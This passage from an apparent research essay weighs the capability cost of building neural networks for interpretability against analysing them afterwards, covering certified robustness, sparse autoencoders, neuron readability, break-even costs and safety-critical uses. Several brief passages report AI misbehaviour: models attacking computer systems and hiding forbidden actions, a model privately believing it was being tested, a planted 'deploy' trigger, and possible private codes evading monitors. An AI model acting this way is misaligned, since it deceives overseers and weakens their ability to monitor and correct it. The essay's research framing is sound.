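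They also use an artificial example to prove that robustness can require vastly more data. Each input has many large features that are randomly +1 or −1, and a table assigns an arbitrary label to every combination of them. One more feature gives the label directly but is so small that an adversary can erase it. An ordinary classifier needs only the small feature. A robust one has to learn the table, and its training examples tell it nothing about combinations it hasn't seen. With 22 large features there are about 4.2 million combinations, so 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of them. The robust classifier would be right barely more than half the time, although a perfect robust classifier exists.

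When Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, only about 2% of the variation remained, but an ordinary network trained on what was left was still about 85% accurate. Much of what ordinary networks rely on is therefore too faint for a robust network to use.

Researchers disagree about whether network size is also a bottleneck. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), which introduced BRONet, argues that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to learn large margins. Prach and Lampert found that their networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training images with almost perfect certified accuracy, even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on new images. Their evidence is stronger for CIFAR-10, and LipNeXt's overfitting supports their finding. On ImageNet, which has far more images, LipNeXt's steady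 gains suggest that size is still a limit. A designer who wants both kinds of accuracy probably has to increase data and size together.

Generated images partly substitute for real ones. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), training on generated images raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 by about 4 points, to 69.05%. It also reduced the need for other protection against overfitting. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lowered SortNet's certified accuracy from 39.7% to 37.4% without generated images, but raised it from 41.3% to 41.8% with them.

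Realistic amounts of data and compute may not be enough to close the gap. Brau and colleagues describe a scaling law for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their best network, trained on 300 million generated images using more than 10²¹ operations, withstands attacks on 74% of images. They predict from the law that accuracy under attack will level off at around 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times more. These figures are for resistance to attacks, without proof that the networks are robust.

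### A better trade-off at larger size

LipNeXt's gains with size show that the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy improves as networks grow. But ordinary networks improve with size too, so these gains don't show that the accuracy lost to certification shrinks. Suppose a certified network's standard accuracy rises from 60% to 70% as it grows, while that of an ordinary network of the same size rises from 75% to 88%. The loss would then grow from 15 points to 18.

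Measuring how the accuracy loss changes with network size requires a certified network and an ordinary one at each of several sizes. Hu and colleagues instead compare LipNeXt with other certified designs. Mao and colleagues compare certified networks with an ordinary network of the same design in their main benchmark, but only at one size. They think certified training nearly matches ordinary training's accuracy on handwritten digits because the network has enough capacity for that task. If so, larger networks might lose less accuracy on photographs, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

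The same problem affects weight-sparse language models. Widening them lowers their loss and shrinks their circuits, but a dense model given the same extra compute would also improve.

The accuracy gap can shrink even when a constrained network needs many times the parameters or compute of an ordinary one. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so once ordinary networks are close to that limit, almost any improvement in the constrained network narrows the gap. On CIFAR-10, *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme* describes a Lipschitz network that exceeded 90% standard accuracy with fewer than 3 million parameters when trained for accuracy alone. LipNeXt exceeded 90% while also certifying 81.7% of images at 36/255, but it had 512 million parameters and used generated images for training. The two designs differ, so the ratio of about 170 between their parameter counts is only a rough guide to how much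 larger a network must be to combine high accuracy with certified robustness.

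## When is it better to build for analysis than to analyse afterwards?

Analysing an ordinary network after training doesn't reduce its capability, but it takes compute, and the resulting explanations can be incomplete or wrong. A constraint that multiplies the cost of training can therefore still be worthwhile. Building for analysis is usually better when a network is small and its behaviour must be proved, or when its inputs are already named variables. For the largest language models, developers currently do better with post-hoc analysis plus a few constraints that add little to the cost of training.

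### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

Researchers often test an SAE by replacing a model's real activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much the prediction loss rises. Any rise comes from information the SAE missed. OpenAI researchers did this to GPT-4 in 2024, using an SAE with 16 million features. With the reconstructed activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

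Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, wrote that other SAEs of the time did no better. He estimated that inserting one at a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. By the rough power law for ordinary transformers, tenfold and hundredfold reductions in compute raise the loss by about 15% and 32%. Studying a circuit requires inserting SAEs at several layers, which can raise the loss further. Neel Nanda replied that the right scaling curve is hard to find, so these conversions are uncertain.

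Inserting the SAE doesn't make the product less capable, since users still get the original model. The extra loss measures how much the explanation leaves out, and the missing part could include whatever an auditor is looking for.

Newer SAEs also miss some information. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that fully trained SAEs captured about 85% of the variance in a language model's activations. This percentage isn't comparable with the GPT-4 figure, because a small part of the variance can have a large effect on the model's predictions.

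### The compute bill

Training one of these SAEs for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers would add less than half a per cent to the processor time needed to train the model. Each SAE had 73,728 features and took about 12 hours to train on 500 million tokens with a single Nvidia A100, so all 26 would take about 312 hours. Training the model itself, with 2.6 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, would take roughly 70,000 hours on the same processor at 40% of its top speed.

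Public SAE collections take more compute because they cover many layers, sizes and sparsity levels. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024 with more than 400 SAEs, took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. That is still far less than the 8 to 14 times the training compute that the ParityTransformer needs, so the case against SAEs has to rest on their reliability.

### Barely better than random

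Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Each feature was a random direction in 100 dimensions, and about 20 were active at a time. They gave every SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

When some features were common and most were rare, as in real models, all four SAE designs captured about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. They found the common features and missed the rare ones, which makes them poorly suited to catching unusual behaviour. Results also depended heavily on the design. When all 3,200 features were equally common, one design recovered 99.9% of them and another recovered only 3.

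Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions they had prevented from learning properly. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which stores each feature's direction. One version kept a random encoder, another kept random directions, and a third let the directions move only a little from their random starting points. The table gives the main comparison.

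| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance captured | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well automatic descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with individual features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making a targeted change to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Calling the restricted versions "random" somewhat overstates how little they learned, because at least part of each SAE was still training. The third version could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, and turning a random direction 37 degrees towards a real feature raises that to about 0.6. So a restricted SAE could have learned quite a lot about the model.

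These results undermine the tests much more than the SAEs. If an SAE with random directions scores almost as well as a trained one, a high score can't establish that the features are the ones the model uses. Mack and colleagues cite a related result from 2025, in which SAEs trained on transformers with random weights got description scores close to those from trained transformers. Barez and colleagues describe other known problems, including duplicate features and features that change with the random seed used in training.

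### Connections that exist by accident

Even if an SAE found every feature correctly, an auditor would still need to know how the features affect one another, and superposition makes that hard to determine too. Features affect one another through the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than there are features, so two unrelated features can have a strong connection just because their directions overlap. Researchers call these connections interference weights.

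Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic found interference weights in a one-layer transformer (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model outweigh this connection, so the mistake rarely appears in the output. Someone reading the largest weights would mistake the connection for something the model had learned.

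The researchers rewrote the model's 2.9 million parameters as 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, and measured how much each connection changes the predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Sorting the connections by effect also moved "utions" far down the list for "IN".

30% of 331 million is still about 99 million connections. The researchers estimated how much each connection helps by checking whether the loss rises without it. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would take about 8 million connections, nearly three times as many as the original model has parameters. They suspect that a better choice of units would give a sparser description, but nobody has found one for this model.

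The analysis also took more compute than training the model. The researchers used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input. They trained it on 1.64 billion activations, while the transformer had trained on 98 million tokens. Counting parameters and samples, training the transcoder took more than ten times as much compute as training the transformer. The ratio would be far lower for a large model because its own training takes so much compute, but the researchers' most accurate measurements scale badly to large models.

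### Built-in features against autoencoders

The ParityTransformer allows the most direct comparison, because Mack and colleagues trained SAEs on dense models with nearly the same loss. The ParityTransformer's MLPs can't use anything its features leave out, which is an advantage no SAE can match.

This seems to make the features better for changing what the model does. In three tests, the researchers edited features to change the pronoun after a phrase such as "The nurse said that", which person receives an object, or which number the model treats as large enough. The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than the SAEs on all three. Its lead was smallest on the test about who receives an object, which relies heavily on attention, and the attention blocks have no bottleneck. It was also easier to steer towards a chosen concept, with a best score of about 0.23 against 0.18 for the SAEs, and the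 quality of its writing fell less as the steering got stronger.

The ParityTransformer also had almost no feature absorption, which happens when a narrow feature replaces a broader one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might be inactive on "short" because another feature already represents that word. An auditor who relied on the broader feature would miss some cases without warning.

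SAE features did better on automatic interpretability, which measures how well a language model's descriptions of features predict when they are active. The random baseline results make this weaker evidence for SAEs than it looks. The ParityTransformer's small lead in detecting known concepts is also weak evidence, because restricted SAEs did well on that kind of test too. Its low absorption and the smaller number of edits it needed are more convincing evidence in its favour.

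A more practical test had no clear winner. Mack and colleagues trained models to follow the word "deploy" with "confidential", then used the features to search for the documents responsible, 100 of which were mixed with 12,800 clean ones. The ParityTransformer's features and the SAE features both found more of the responsible documents than chance would, but most of what they returned was clean. The ParityTransformer had the advantage of not needing a separate SAE for each of its 12 layers.

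In all these comparisons, the ParityTransformers trained on far more text than their dense partners, which may explain part of the built-in features' lead. Choosing between the two approaches also requires knowing what a dense model and SAEs could achieve with the same total compute. That dense model would be considerably more capable, but nobody has made the comparison.

### Ordinary neurons may be easier to read than expected

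Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable. If neurons can in fact be interpreted, analysing an ordinary model may not require a second network like an SAE, and there is less reason to give up capability for a special architecture.

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argue that it was largely a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. From preliminary checks on Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He says the figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the analysis includes.

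Cammarata's evidence from image models bears more directly on capability cost. Almost no neurons were easy to interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier that shaped many researchers' views. Cammarata retrained it with architectural changes that other developers had introduced to help deep layers learn. The network's size and training data stayed the same, but 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If this result holds up, better engineering can make networks somewhat easier to interpret without reducing their capability.

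*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. By the rough power law, a model trained with about 1.6 times less compute would have a similar loss. This gap is much smaller than those Bushnaq estimated for SAEs, though the models and methods differ.

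They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. The 95% accuracy is less impressive for searching ordinary text. If a neuron is active in one passage in 100, and the model is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive passages, only about one in six of the passages it picks out will activate the neuron.

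In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic-affiliated researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's output instead of what activates them. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron adds "John" in response to questions on two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Earlier researchers may have concluded that such neurons are unreadable partly because they looked only at the neurons' inputs.

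But even when each neuron is readable, a large model can need too many of them on each token for anyone to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss for each. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This number also rose with size in the other three dense families.

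The same study found that Goodfire's result depends on whether it includes one always-active expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Including that expert raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to 18%, or to 12% with a better way of choosing neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent clarity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into groups of similar tokens.

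The choice of text could also matter. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests repeating the experiments on gibberish, attempts to bypass safety training, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. An auditor cares most about unusual inputs like these, and a description that works on ordinary web text might fail on them.

Neurons are already useful for some safety work. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used them to detect harmful text without any extra training. The neurons usually did better than a keyword search and worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. Together with the sparse neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues, these results mean that the post-hoc method needing the least compute now competes with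 the one needing more, and any design with built-in interpretability has to beat both.

### From full explanations to translations

Some of the largest interpretability teams have lowered their aims. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team was moving away from its long-term plan to explain models completely by breaking them into parts. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

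Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning catches less. Explaining a model completely has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text looks feasible. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such translations, although Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

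*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these tools, which uses two copies of the model under study. The first is trained to describe an activation in words, and the second to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

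The training doesn't directly reward a description for being true or easy to understand. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, or the first could write something plausible that happens to help the second. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. Running the tool on everything would also take a lot of compute, since describing a single activation in 100 tokens takes about as much as having the model write 100 tokens. But the tool works on existing models and can suggest answers to questions that nobody thought of during training.

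### A break-even calculation

The choice between building in and analysing afterwards depends partly on how many models share the cost. Suppose ordinary training costs $10 million and a constraint multiplies this by *m*. The developer adapts the trained model into *n* versions for different customers. Each ordinary version needs its own post-hoc analysis at a cost of *P*, while the versions of the constrained model stay analysable without further work. Building in is then cheaper when

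(*m* − 1) · $10 million < *n* · *P*

The table gives the number of versions at which the two costs are equal. It uses multipliers of 1.06 for separating one subject by gradient masking, 8 for the ParityTransformer and 100 for weight-sparse training. The last two are the lower estimates.

| Post-hoc analysis per version | *m* = 1.06 | *m* = 8 | *m* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 12 | 1,400 | 19,800 |
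| $1 million | Fewer than 1 | 70 | 990 |
| $5 million | Fewer than 1 | 14 | 198 |

If post-hoc analysis costs $1 million, a tenth of the training cost, gradient masking is cheaper from the first version. The ParityTransformer needs more than 70 versions to become cheaper than post-hoc analysis, and few developers would make that many from one model.

Higher running costs can remove even this advantage. Suppose a constrained model costs 20% more to run, about the same as the large ParityTransformer's extra time per token in training. If running each ordinary version costs $3 million, the constraint adds $600,000 and reduces the saving to $400,000 per version. The break-even point at *m* = 8 then rises from 70 versions to 175. If running each ordinary version costs $5 million, the extra running cost equals the saving, so the constrained model never breaks even.

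If the developer trains each model from scratch, the number of models, *n*, cancels out. The constraint is then cheaper only if its extra training cost per model is below *P*. For a $1 million analysis, the multiplier must be below 1.1.

These calculations assume that both approaches are equally good at finding problems. If the built-in version instead lowers the chance of a $500 million failure by one percentage point, it saves another $5 million per version on average, and the break-even point at *m* = 8 falls from 70 versions to 12. The case for an expensive constraint therefore depends mainly on how many more failures it would prevent, which nobody has measured. Post-hoc analysis could also cost less than assumed, because an SAE or a set of neuron descriptions made for one version may still work on the next.

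### A collision-avoidance controller

The need for a proof can determine whether a small controller should be built for analysis. In an early design for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid other aircraft, 45 small networks of 300 neurons each replaced a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network used information such as the other aircraft's distance, angle and speed to recommend whether to turn.

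A regulator needs to know that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The list of readable features an SAE produces can't establish that. People can write the condition as limits on the network's inputs and outputs because every input is a physical quantity with a known meaning.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved some properties of this kind and found counterexamples to others, using networks that nobody had trained for verification. It therefore makes sense to try a verifier on the ordinary network first. If the verifier runs out of time, the network can be retrained for faster verification. Retraining a network this small takes little compute, and this kind of training barely reduced accuracy on handwritten digits. A larger loss of accuracy could still be acceptable, since a slightly more accurate controller without the proof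 may not be allowed to fly. Every manufacturer faces the same rule, so it disadvantages none of them. The proof does not cover faulty sensors or a badly chosen safety condition, which need separate checks.

### Decisions about patients and borrowers

Medical and credit data usually come in tables with named columns, so nobody has to discover the concepts. Retraining a model also takes only minutes or hours. An additive model with about 4% more error than boosted trees is therefore a sensible first choice, provided the developer measures the difference on their own data.

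The readable curves can also reveal errors that don't show up in a test score. Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that models of pneumonia risk had learned that asthma lowers the chance of death. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals gave them more intensive care. Using such a model to send those patients home would have been dangerous, even though it would have looked accurate on old records. With an additive model, doctors can see the asthma term and remove it.

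In lending, the requirement is usually for reasons rather than a proof. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. An additive model provides those reasons directly, as each input's contribution to the score, whereas a post-hoc explanation of boosted trees might not match how the model reached its decision.

The gap in accuracy can still be large enough to matter. If an opaque model would prevent 20 more defaults a year at $5,000 each, choosing the additive one costs the lender $100,000 a year. That may be less than the cost of producing and defending post-hoc explanations for thousands of decisions. A lender with millions of customers might prefer the opaque model, especially if its rivals can use one. In medicine, the extra errors fall on patients, so if the gap is large and well tested, a hospital would have good reason to use the more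 accurate model and put more work into checking it. Images and long clinical notes are a different problem because they have no ready-made columns.

### A frontier language model

A frontier language model meets almost none of the conditions that favour building for analysis. Nobody can yet state "never deceives the user" in a form that a verifier could check. People can name many topics, but they don't know which internal concepts matter for deception or how a new model will represent them. Retraining is extremely expensive, and if a problem appears only after release, post-hoc tools can be applied to it the same day.

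Competition makes a high multiplier worse. If a developer's training compute triples every year, a multiplier of 8 sets its models back by almost two years. If only one company accepted this delay, it would lose customers to rivals with less analysable models, and people would end up using those models anyway. If a rule imposed the same multiplier on every developer, none would fall behind the others, but all their models would be less capable for a given budget. That could be worth it if post-hoc analysis kept missing dangerous behaviour, but the evidence for the ParityTransformer's features is still far too limited to justify such a rule.

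The case for building in a constraint can be stronger when it has little effect on capability. Madsen and colleagues expect a concept module like Steerling-8B's to take up less than 1% of the parameters at frontier scale. They also rightly object that a post-hoc probe can find information in a model's activations without showing that the model uses it. Their module could supplement other analysis if it turns out to reduce capability only slightly, but its effect on capability has not yet been measured at 8 billion parameters.

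The best case for building a frontier model for analysis is probably to isolate hazardous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. Developers know in advance what they want to isolate, and gradient masking can isolate it with little loss of capability, at least in small models. Removing the knowledge after training looks unpromising, because Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous cybersecurity facts seemed to hide them instead. Before relying on gradient masking in a frontier model, a developer would have to check that the capability loss stays small at larger sizes.
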